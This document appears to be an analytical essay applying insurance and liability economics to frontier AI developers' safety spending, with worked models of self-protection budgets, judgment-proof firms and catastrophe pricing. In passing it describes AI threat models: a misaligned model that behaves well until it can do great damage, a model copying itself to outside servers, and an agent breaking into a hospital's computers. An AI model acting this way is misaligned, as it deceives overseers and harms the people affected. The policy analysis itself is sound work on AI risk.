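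The 6% is a share of research computing, which excludes the computing power used to serve customers. Anthropic spent $5.6bn on computing power for all purposes in the second quarter. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would have been about $340m, or 3% of that quarter's revenue. The actual amount was lower, because much of the computing power served customers. Neither the 6% nor the $340m includes salaries, so neither measures the whole safety budget.

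No other large developer appears to have published a comparable measurement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes in its economic model that safety starts at about 9% of research computing.

The best-known figure in this area comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the work. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share.

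Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the promised amount would have shrunk as a share of its total computing power. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and made no promise about what it would buy later. If its total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have made up 10% of it after one year and 2.5% after three. By contrast, a regulator recalculates an insurer's capital requirement as the business grows and can intervene when the insurer falls short.

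Anthropic's own commitments could push its spending up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires extra precautions in response to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo found that Anthropic has told investors it may "imminently" meet that definition. The company also warns investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position.

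### What counts as safety

Some research makes models both safer and more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those the raters prefer. Researchers concerned with alignment did much of the early work on this technique, which developers used to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Tests that find a model's errors can also show its developers what to train next.

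Suppose a laboratory uses 3 of its 100 units of research computing for work that improves only safety, 6 for work that improves both safety and capability, and 91 for work that improves only capability. The safety share is 3% if the laboratory counts only the first group and 9% if it also counts the second. Managers could triple the reported share without reallocating any computing, much as Silicon Valley Bank's managers lowered its reported risk without selling any bonds.

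Both counts are valid for different purposes. Work that makes a harm less likely and also speeds up the developer belongs in the total when estimating how much less likely the harm has become, but not when checking whether the developer has slowed down.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, choose the stricter count. Any work that improves capabilities falls on the capabilities side, even if it improves safety as well. They concede that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many borderline cases. Their example of a disclosure divides a company's computing power like this:

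| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this hypothetical company, research that does not advance capabilities uses 4% of all computing power, or about 6% of the computing power used for research. Including the systems that check for misuse raises the share of all computing power to 8%. The company could report any of these three figures in a press release as its safety share.

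### Could anyone check the figure?

Outsiders have so far had limited means of doing so. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, where they would monitor figures such as the safety share.

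Dean and Larsen propose something closer to a financial audit. A company would record each computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since chips differ in power, and then use AI and people to sort the jobs by purpose. Every two weeks or so it would publish the share of computing used for each purpose, its method, an estimate of its errors and a random sample of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. An independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want these reports to carry penalties for false statements, eventually as part of a company's financial disclosures.

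They think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to mislead them. This is a forecast for a system that nobody has yet built. The figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6%, which is an estimate of how much research computing goes to safety.

An error of that size matters more when the quantity being checked is small. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a coordinated slowdown, in which capability work might fall from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. An error of six percentage points would hardly obscure a change that large. But if safety research uses only 4% of the computing power, the error is larger than the quantity being measured. An auditor who could confirm the slowdown might then be unable to tell whether the company had doubled its safety research or stopped it.

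## Does safety spending pay for losses or prevent them?

Even if auditors could measure a developer's safety research exactly, an actuary would not know where to put it on the balance sheet. An insurer uses assets such as bonds to pay claims, and its choice of assets doesn't affect how many houses burn down. Safety research doesn't pay claims but, if it works, makes them rarer or smaller, so the spending changes the liabilities themselves. The comparison with asset-liability management therefore has this problem even for ordinary losses that a company could afford.

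### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

Economists have had names for these differences since Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, separated three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance pays out after the loss in return for a premium. Self-insurance is spending that lowers the size of a loss if it happens, as sprinklers do in a warehouse. Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as replacing the warehouse's faulty wiring. (Companies often use "self-insurance" to mean setting money aside instead of buying a policy, which is a different thing.)

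Most of what AI developers call safety work is self-protection or self-insurance:

| Activity | Chance of a loss | Size of a loss | Pays claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | lower | sometimes lower | no |
| Filters against misuse | lower | little change | no |
| Incident response | little change | lower | no |
| Cash reserves | no change | no change | yes |

Misuse filters block requests such as help with a cyberattack. An incident-response team limits damage after something goes wrong, for example by withdrawing a faulty model within an hour. Only the cash reserve behaves like an asset in an insurer's portfolio.

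Whether a safety measure is self-insurance or self-protection depends on what counts as the loss. For example, a monitoring system might catch an AI agent an hour after it has broken into a hospital's computers, before it copies any records. The monitoring is self-insurance if the loss is the break-in, but self-protection if the loss is the theft of the records.

### How much prevention is worth buying

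Suppose that a developer faces one possible loss, L, in the coming year. Without safety spending the loss has probability p0, and after spending s it has probability

p(s) = p0·e^(−ks)

The constant k measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so later dollars achieve less than earlier ones. The developer wants the lowest total of safety spending and average loss:

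C(s) = s + p(s)·L

The first dollar of spending saves k·p0·L dollars on average. If that is $1 or less, the best budget is zero. Otherwise the developer should go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when

k·p0·L·e^(−ks) = 1, so s* = ln(k·p0·L) / k

Take p0 = 10%, L = $50bn and k = 0.5 per $bn. The loss is one that Anthropic, with roughly $225bn to draw on, could pay. In billions of dollars:

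| Safety spending | Chance of the loss | Average loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.00 | 6.1% | 3.03 | 4.03 |
| 1.83 | 4.0% | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| 3.00 | 2.2% | 1.12 | 4.12 |
| 5.00 | 0.8% | 0.41 | 5.41 |

The best budget is about $1.8bn. It leaves a 4% chance of losing $50bn, because reducing that chance further would cost more than it saves. If the possible loss doubled to $100bn, the best budget would rise to $3.2bn and the chance of the loss would halve.

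As research becomes more effective (higher k), the best safety budget first rises and then falls. In this example, the developer should spend nothing if k is 0.2 or less. The best budget peaks at $1.84bn when k is about 0.54 and drops to $0.64bn at k = 5, because a small amount of very effective research removes most of the risk. The best budget never exceeds p0·L/e, or about 37% of the average loss without any safety spending.

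### Nobody has measured k

These inputs are all invented, and k is the hardest to estimate from data. Suppose one group of companies spent nothing on safety and another spent $1.83bn each a year, and their true annual chances of a loss were 10% and 4% respectively. A statistician would need about 280 company-years of records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The technology would change many times before anyone could collect that many records.

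Developers can measure some narrower effects much sooner, for example by sending a filter thousands of dangerous requests and counting how many get through. But to turn that count into the probability of a $50bn loss, someone has to judge how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them.

The shape of the curve is also a guess. *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2024) likewise assumes that effort lowers the probability of a loss towards zero with diminishing returns. But it also assumes that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, which rules out one reason for a budget of zero. Real safety research might follow neither curve. It might achieve nothing for years and then a great deal, or leave some risk that no budget removes.

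The value of k also depends partly on which safety work the money buys. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, points out in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose measures that satisfy them, whether or not those measures reduce much risk. Part of a larger budget could then go to measures that do little for safety. Redwood also counts more than money as a cost of safety. One measure it suggests is how far a precaution slows the developer down, which might be equivalent to a 20% slowdown across all the company's staff and computing power. Accounts that recorded only the safety team's salaries would leave out that cost.

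### When k could take two values

Stochastic ALM deals with unknown quantities by including several possible values, and the developer can do the same with k. Suppose that k is either 0.25 or 1, with equal probability, and the other inputs stay as they were. The developer now minimises

C(s) = s + ½·p0·L·e^(−0.25s) + ½·p0·L·e^(−s)

In billions of dollars:

| What the developer knows | Best budget | Average total cost |
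|---|---|---|
| k is 0.25 | 0.89 | 4.89 |
| k is 1 | 1.61 | 2.61 |
| Only that the two are equally likely | 1.48 | 3.78 |

A developer that could learn k before setting its budget would have an average total cost of $3.75bn, halfway between the first two rows. That is only about $25m less than if it set the budget without knowing k. Total cost changes slowly around the best budget, so a moderate mistake adds little. A budget of $1.48bn makes total cost about $41m higher than the best budget would if k is 0.25, and about $9m higher if k is 1.

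That result depends on both values of k being high enough to justify some spending. If k were equally likely to be 0, which would make the research useless, or 1, the best single budget would be $0.92bn. Knowing k first would be worth about $610m, because half the time the developer could avoid spending anything.

In the first example, a developer would gain much more from raising k than from knowing it. Raising k from 0.25 to 1 would save $2.3bn. Redwood Research similarly distinguishes improving safety techniques, so that each sacrifice yields more safety, from persuading a developer to make larger sacrifices. The budget in this model covers only spending on safety at a given k, so a developer would also have to decide how much to invest in better techniques.

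### When insurance replaces prevention

Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, since a company whose insurer will pay for the damage has less reason to limit it. Self-protection can be either a substitute for market insurance or a complement to it. Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, explain that which one it is depends on how sensitive the premium is to the company's efforts.

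With k = 0.5 again, if an insurer covers half of the $50bn loss for a fixed premium, the developer has only $25bn at stake, and its best safety budget falls from $1.83bn to $0.45bn. If the insurer covers 60% or more, the best budget is zero. But if the insurer covers the whole loss, observes the safety work and charges the average loss plus 20%, the premium falls by $1.20 whenever safety spending lowers the average loss by $1. The best budget then rises to $2.2bn, compared with $1.83bn without insurance.

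Li and colleagues find the same reversal in a more general model, in which the buyer chooses its insurance and effort together and losses can vary in size. Insurance and self-protection are complements if the insurer can see the buyer's effort, and substitutes if it cannot. An insurer of AI developers could not yet see much of their effort, because outsiders can check little of their safety work.

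Unlike insurance, self-protection also makes the worst outcome worse. Insurance pays out after a loss, but a developer that spends $1.83bn on self-protection and suffers the loss anyway is $1.83bn worse off than if it had spent nothing. For this reason, a more cautious company does not necessarily buy more self-protection, as the economists Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved in 1985. A company that cared only about its worst possible outcome would buy none.

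The measures that insurers use for capital have a related problem, because a developer that used them to judge its safety research would see no benefit from the first $5.9bn. At $1.83bn of safety spending, the developer's chance of a loss has fallen from 10% to 4%, but its 99.5% value-at-risk is still $50bn. The value-at-risk stays there until the chance falls to 0.5%, at a budget of just under $6bn, and then drops to zero. Expected shortfall at the same level also stays at $50bn up to that point, but then declines gradually.

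### Scenarios that depend on the plan

A life insurer can draw its scenarios first and then search for the best portfolio, because its trades barely affect interest rates (though those of British pension funds did in 2022). An AI developer cannot separate the two steps so easily, because its safety spending changes how likely each scenario is. Its capability work can change the scenarios too, since a more capable model may be able to cause larger losses or may be harder to make safe. Rivals may also react to the developer's choices. Scenarios drawn before the developer chooses its plan may therefore assume different choices from the ones it makes.

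Mathematicians call this decision-dependent, or endogenous, uncertainty. Dupačová, in *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty*, writes the problem as

minimise ∫ f(x, ω)·P_x(dω)

where x is the decision, ω is what happens and f is the resulting cost. An ordinary stochastic programme has a single set of probabilities P. Here each decision has its own, hence the subscript x. ALM itself contains mild cases. In Dupačová's example, what a pension fund pays its members depends on its investment returns, and so on its own decisions. The fund can partly avoid the difficulty by promising a fixed minimum and treating departures from it as a penalty.

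A modeller can handle the developer's problem by keeping the scenarios and changing their weights. Suppose a simulation of 10,000 possible years with no safety spending produces a loss in 1,000 of them. Spending $1.83bn cuts the chance of a loss from 10% to 4%. The modeller multiplies the weight of every loss year by 0.4 and the weight of every other year by 0.96/0.9, or about 1.07, which keeps the total weight the same. *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse* (Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard, 2018) gives the general formula, in which the scaling factor is itself a decision.

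Reweighting requires no new simulation, but the modeller must know the scaling factor for every possible budget, which means knowing k. Reweighting also cannot add a scenario missing from the original simulation. If only the developer's next model could cause some kind of harm, reweighting the present model's scenarios would not reveal it.

Sometimes a modeller can avoid decision-dependent probabilities by describing the problem differently. Hellemo and colleagues use the example of a dam, whose design does not affect how much water the river brings. An engineer can therefore sample the river's flows first, then calculate which floods a given design would survive. This approach partly works for filters against misuse, where attempted attacks correspond to the river's flows and the filter to the dam. It works less well for alignment research, because the developer builds the source of the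 danger as well as the defence.

### What the harder method costs

Ordinary stochastic programmes are often convex, which means that their total cost is shaped like a bowl, so a computer can find the lowest point by continuing to move downhill. Dupačová warns that the total cost may not be convex when decisions affect probabilities, even if the cost in each outcome is.

Adding incident response to the example can make a computer miss the cheapest plan. Suppose each $1bn spent on incident response removes $12bn from the possible loss, up to a maximum of $3bn of spending. A developer that spends the full $3bn on incident response and nothing on self-protection reduces the loss to $14bn and has a total cost of $4.4bn. Any small change to this plan raises the total cost, so a computer that searches by making small cost-reducing changes would stop there. Yet spending $1.83bn on self-protection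 and nothing on incident response brings the total cost down to $3.83bn. Each kind of spending reduces the benefit of the other, because incident response shrinks the loss that self-protection would prevent, and self-protection makes it less likely that incident response will be needed.

Problems of this kind need slower methods that search more widely, and Hellemo and colleagues used a commercial program designed for them. The methods are improving. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) extends a standard technique and reports that the extended version is extremely effective on large versions of three production-planning problems. There is also an application to ALM. *A decision-dependent randomness stochastic program for asset-liability management model* (2021) helps a lender price consumer loans when customers may refuse the loan or default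 on it. A lender can estimate those responses from earlier customers' records, but an AI developer has no equivalent records for large losses.

Safety research can also teach the developer what k is. Similarly, an oil company that drills a test well learns how much oil a field contains without changing the amount. Modellers have long treated such decisions as buying information. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) allows for tests that give only partial information. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) models a company that can pay to reduce its uncertainty about demand and then use what it learns.

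A developer's safety research changes both the probabilities of outcomes and when information arrives. In 2018, Hellemo and colleagues knew of no published problem in which decisions did both. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) offers a framework that can represent both effects if the decision-maker has a limited number of options and each uncertain event has a limited number of outcomes. It also notes that earlier work on research portfolios found such problems much harder to solve.

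### Choosing capability and safety together

Let c be the developer's spending on capability work and R(c) the revenue that results. The developer then chooses both budgets to maximise

R(c) − c − s − p(s, c)·L(c)

Suppose a capability project would earn $0.9bn after its own costs but raise the possible loss from $50bn to $75bn, with p0 = 10% and k = 0.5 as before. An optimiser using scenarios drawn before the decision would count the whole $0.9bn as a gain. If the developer goes ahead and keeps its safety budget at $1.83bn, the average loss rises by $1bn, so the project loses $0.1bn. Raising the safety budget to $2.64bn would cut the chance of a loss to 2.7% and keep the average loss at $2bn, so the project would gain about $0.09bn. The project is therefore worth doing only with the extra safety spending, which a company could easily miss if separate departments set the two budgets.

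Capability work can also make a developer more willing to sacrifice progress for safety. Redwood Research argues that if further progress brings diminishing returns, a more powerful developer will give up more of it to reduce risk. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread to competitors through products, new employees, conversation and hacking.

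## What happens when the loss is larger than the company?

The developer in those examples could pay for anything that went wrong. A developer that might cause more damage than it can pay for has less reason to prevent that damage. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could face damages of $100,000. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, since nobody can collect the rest. Lawyers and economists call a person or company in this position judgment-proof.

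Limited liability extends the same logic to a company's owners. Shareholders can lose what their shares are worth, but people harmed by the company generally cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100m of assets and a plan for a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely.

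Society would want the safety budget that minimises s + p(s)·L, as in the earlier examples. Suppose that the law imposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company that has assets y and is indifferent to risk instead minimises

s + p(s)·y

Shavell proved that a company takes no care if its assets are small enough, and that above that point care rises with assets. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because if the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for damages they would otherwise escape. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies do behave this way, and that compulsory insurance can help.

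### The spending model with a $5tn loss

The policy writer Dean Ball gives the example of a cyberattack that does $5tn of damage with the help of an Anthropic model, at a time when Anthropic was worth $800bn. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the example and includes a small model based on it. The spending model used for smaller losses can also be applied here, with the loss, L, set to $5tn. Suppose that without safety spending the chance of the loss in the coming year, p0, is 1%, and that k is still 0.5 per $bn. The best budget is then s* = ln(k·p0·L) / k.

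If the developer counts the whole loss, k·p0·L = 0.5 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 25. The budget is then ln(25) / 0.5 = 3.22 / 0.5, or $6.44bn.

A developer that counts only what its shareholders can lose would replace L with the company's value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965bn in mid-2026, so the product is 4.83, its logarithm is 1.57 and the budget is $3.15bn.

The developer might instead count only the money it has to hand. With the roughly $225bn that Anthropic has had since its share sale, the product is 1.125 and the budget is $0.24bn. With the $147bn it had at the end of September, the product is 0.73. The first dollar of safety spending would save the company only 73 cents, so the best budget is zero. In billions of dollars:

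| What the developer counts | Amount at stake | Best safety budget | Chance of the loss | Average harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 5,000 | 6.44 | 0.04% | 2.0 |
| The company's value | 965 | 3.15 | 0.21% | 10.4 |
| Funds after the share sale | 225 | 0.24 | 0.89% | 44.4 |
| Funds before the share sale | 147 | 0 | 1.00% | 50.0 |

Moving from the second row to the first would cost $3.3bn and avoid $8.4bn of average harm. The company would not do it, because nearly all of the saving would go to other people.

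The gap of $3.3bn between the first two budgets equals ln(L/y) / k, so it doesn't depend on p0, provided p0 is high enough to justify some spending in both cases. Nor does it depend much on Anthropic's exact value, which has changed since mid-2026. Doubling that value would add $1.4bn to the company's budget. The budget of zero is more sensitive to p0. It applies to any developer with less than 1 / (k·p0) to lose, which is $200bn here. If p0 were 2%, that threshold would be $100bn and a developer with $147bn to lose would spend about $0.8bn. If p0 were below 0.04%, even someone who counted the whole $5tn would spend nothing.

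To predict a company's safety spending, it is probably better to cap the loss at the company's value than at its cash, because shareholders lose all of that value in a bankruptcy. Baker would set the cap at about half the company's value, since much of it is goodwill that a huge lawsuit would destroy before the company paid out the rest. That would lower the budget from $3.15bn to $1.76bn. Cash is closer to what victims could collect, although they would probably have to share it with Anthropic's computing suppliers and other creditors.

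A small effect also works in the other direction. Some of the money a developer spends on safety would otherwise go to victims after a loss, so the safety work costs the developer less than the full price. At a 1% chance of a loss, this discount is at most one cent per dollar.

### When careful companies owe nothing

Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under this rule, because a company can avoid all liability by taking due care.

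Suppose that courts define due care as spending $6.44bn. A developer worth $965bn can spend that and owe nothing, or it can spend $3.15bn and accept an average loss of $2bn, for a total of $5.15bn. The second choice is cheaper, so the developer would choose to be negligent. A developer worth more than L/e, or about $1.84tn, would take full care, even though $1.84tn would cover only 37% of the harm.

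Courts could get more safety from the smaller company by setting a lower standard. The company would comply with any standard that cost up to $5.15bn, which is $2bn more than it would spend under strict liability. To set such a standard, a court would need an estimate of k.

### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

Several legal scholars think that this problem already distorts what developers spend. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, names it as one of three main causes of underinvestment in safety, alongside competition between developers and slow regulation. Friedman uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark, which by one estimate cost the United States $16tn. No AI company could pay that, so Friedman proposes that the other developers cover what the responsible one could not. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, treats developers' inability to pay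 full damages as the main distortion, as Trout did in earlier work.

In December 2025 Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reached a different view and admitted that it "came as a surprise". Trout asked whether developers could pay $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout considered Anthropic doubtful because investors then valued it at about $60bn, but thought that it might be able to raise the money. Anthropic now has $225bn to draw on and could pay the $20bn, so Trout's view is stronger by Trout's own test.

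However, Ball's $5tn is 250 times as large as $20bn. A developer worth $3tn would be $2tn short after a loss of that size, and under strict liability it would spend $5.4bn on safety instead of $6.4bn. A large company can also reduce what it has at stake by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which loss to consider. Trout asks what insurance could correct, while Friedman is concerned with losses so far beyond what an insurer can cover that it can do little about them.

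Trout also argues that other distortions matter more, even for companies that could not pay. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if the law made their companies hold $20bn in cash, or even $80bn. The model gives a similar result for Anthropic, whose share sale brought in nearly $80bn. If Anthropic counts only the money it has on hand, the sale raises its best safety budget from zero to just $0.24bn.

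The paper blames four things in particular.

- **The race for customers.** Developers have good commercial reasons to stop chatbots from making things up, because customers notice. Work on rare disasters wins few customers, and a start-up that falls behind may not survive long enough to benefit from it.
- **Research that helps rivals.** One developer pays for a safety technique and the others can copy it.
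- **A shared reputation.** After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the evidence began to embarrass both. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, because the publicity was hurting everyone. A careless AI developer would likewise damage its competitors but bear only its own share of the cost.
- **Overconfidence.** Trout expects it to be common in a young industry run by optimistic founders.

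The evidence for all this is mixed. In one survey, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. A smaller share wanted "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, but a change of wording is weak evidence for that.

The model can at least compare the sizes of these effects. Anything that divides the benefit a developer sees in a dollar of safety spending by a factor f cuts its budget by ln(f) / k, until the budget reaches zero. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose that all five are equally dangerous, that the other four do no safety research of their own, and that they can use everything the first one discovers. The best budget for the first developer, counting all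 the harm that it could prevent, is then $9.7bn. The factors below are guesses:

| Distortion | Divides the benefit by | Cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only $965bn of a $5tn loss | 5.2 | $3.3bn |
| Believes the chance is 0.1% when it is 1% | 10 | $4.6bn |
| Ignores the benefit to four rivals | 5 | $3.2bn |
| Loses a dollar's worth of ground to rivals for each dollar spent on safety | 2 | $1.4bn |

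Together, the four reduce the budget to zero. A law that made the developer count the whole $5tn, but left the other three alone, would raise the budget to only $0.4bn. Correcting the overconfidence alone would raise it to $1.8bn. With these numbers, Trout is right that removing judgment-proofness would achieve little by itself. But the cap accounts for a large part of the total reduction, and it would reduce safety spending by $3.3bn even if every developer were well informed and cooperative.

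### Why asset-liability management misses the gap

Asset-liability management measures results for the institution. Suppose a developer with $225bn must choose between two projects, one with a 1% chance of causing $300bn of harm and the other with a 1% chance of causing $5tn. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, but it would lose only its $225bn. In a simulation, both projects would have the same chance of insolvency and leave the company with the same final wealth in every scenario. An optimiser that maximised the company's wealth would choose the second project if it earned a dollar more.

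Adding a solvency standard does not change this. To meet a 99.5% standard, the developer would have to halve its 1% chance of insolvency, which in the model takes $1.4bn of safety spending whether the possible harm is $300bn or $5tn.

An insurer has the same blind spot, but unlike a developer it can exclude the largest risks from its policies.

A modeller could add a penalty for every dollar of harm the company leaves unpaid, much as pension models penalise a shortfall. At one dollar per unpaid dollar, the recommended budget would return to $6.44bn. Anthropic's directors might justify the penalty by their duty to consider the people the company affects. But the penalty would be voluntary, and a competitor that left it out would have more to spend on capability.

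### If nobody is left to sue

A richer company or a larger insurance policy would narrow the gap between the loss from a $5tn cyberattack and the money available to cover it. Neither would help with extinction, because the company would expect to pay no damages however much it owned.

Shareholders would lose everything if humanity went extinct, as they would in any other disaster that destroys the company. The model's recommended amount is therefore the same $3.15bn for a 1% chance of either. The people who run a developer have personal reasons to avoid extinction, but liability law gives them no additional reason.

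Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too, to the extent that the risks are correlated. This is plausible for measures that stop a model from copying itself to outside servers, but less so for a filter that blocks requests for help with crimes, if the greater danger comes from a model acting on its own. Trout has also proposed that governments charge developers a premium for risks that private insurers cannot cover. For extinction, the premium would be a tax, because the government would never pay a claim, but it could spend the money on safety beforehand.

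### Damages before the catastrophe

Courts could also make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In 2024 Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The award would reflect the larger harm that the developer risked and could never have paid for. This is one of the few ways a lawsuit could make a developer pay for the risk of extinction, since no one could sue afterward. However, a near miss that injures nobody usually doesn't give anyone grounds to sue.

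Suppose that 20 such accidents happen for every $5tn catastrophe, and that safety work makes both rarer at the same rate. A developer worth $965bn would leave $4,035bn of the catastrophe unpaid. If courts charged it a twentieth of that, or about $202bn, for each smaller accident, its average costs would rise by exactly the average harm that it now escapes. Its best budget would then be $6.44bn. (This leaves out the ordinary damages for the smaller accidents, and the effect of each payment on the company's value.)

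Weil's proposal faces serious objections. A court would have to estimate how often small accidents foreshadow large ones, and if the true figure were 200 to one, the right charge would be about $20bn instead of $202bn. American courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation, and a $202bn charge for an accident that did $1bn of damage would be far above that ratio.

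The charge could bankrupt the developer too. A company worth $965bn could pay it only if there were more than four smaller accidents for every catastrophe. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide accidents, or to prevent the visible kind without reducing the underlying danger. The method fails completely if the catastrophe comes without any smaller accident first, which is possible if a misaligned model behaves well until it can do great damage.

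### What developers want from liability law

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken opposite sides on whether developers should be liable for catastrophes. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to protect frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1bn of property damage. The protection would apply even if AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Under such a law, a developer could owe damages for destroying $900m of property but not for destroying $5tn of it. Its only financial reasons to prevent the larger loss would be commercial, such as keeping its customers.

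Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that complying with federal safety rules should give a developer neither immunity from lawsuits nor a presumption against liability. In the model, a developer worth $965bn would spend $3.15bn on safety under strict liability. If it could escape all liability by meeting rules that cost $1bn, it would spend only the $1bn. The Institute for Security and Technology, assessing a plan for compulsory federal tests before an AI model's release, treats liability for severe harms as the plan's backstop and as the hardest part to specify.

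Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, drew criticism for overriding some state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its threshold for catastrophic risk would not absolve companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and finds the draft too weak in other respects, including the government's power to block a dangerous model.

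*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Liability is not a separate element, but the audits and inside evaluators could produce the evidence a court would need to decide whether a developer had taken due care.

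## Can a catastrophic AI loss be given a probability and a price?

A government that charged developers a premium for catastrophic risk would need to know how likely a catastrophe is, as would a developer that wanted to count the whole loss in its own budget. Insurers usually estimate this probability from claims records, but there are none to use here because no AI developer has caused a $5tn loss.

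### What a clean record can show

An empty record is still evidence. Suppose that each developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance of n company-years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If five developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe, n is 25 company-years and the bound is about 3 / 25 = 12% a year. Showing that the annual chance is below 0.5%, the figure in Europe's solvency standard, takes 3 / 0.005 = 600 company-years without a catastrophe, which is 120 years for five developers. It would take longer if developers tend to fail together.

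The risk would also have to be the same across those 600 company-years, but models change within months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. A clean record with this year's models is weak evidence about next year's. The record can't help estimate the risk of extinction, because no one would be alive to check it after an extinction.

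Insurers sometimes extrapolate from small losses to large ones. Suppose that AI causes ten losses a year above $10m, and that the number of losses above any size x is proportional to x^(−a). A loss above $5tn then happens about once in 1,000 years if a is 0.7, once in 50,000 years if a is 1, and once in 2.6 million years if a is 1.3. Many years of small losses might be enough to estimate a, but they would not show that a $5tn loss arises in the same way as a $10m one.

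### Two risk measures and a $5tn loss

Suppose that a developer simulates 1,000 years to find the capital that Europe's solvency standard would require. It loses $2bn in ten of them and less in the others. The table turns a few of the quieter years into catastrophes, with amounts in billions of dollars:

| Catastrophic years in 1,000 | Size of each | 99.5% value-at-risk | 99.5% expected shortfall |
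|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Value-at-risk here is the sixth-largest loss, so it is $2bn if there are four catastrophes and $5tn if there are six. A developer's capital requirement could therefore depend on whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.4% or 0.6%, and it would take about 7,000 company-years of data to distinguish those two rates.

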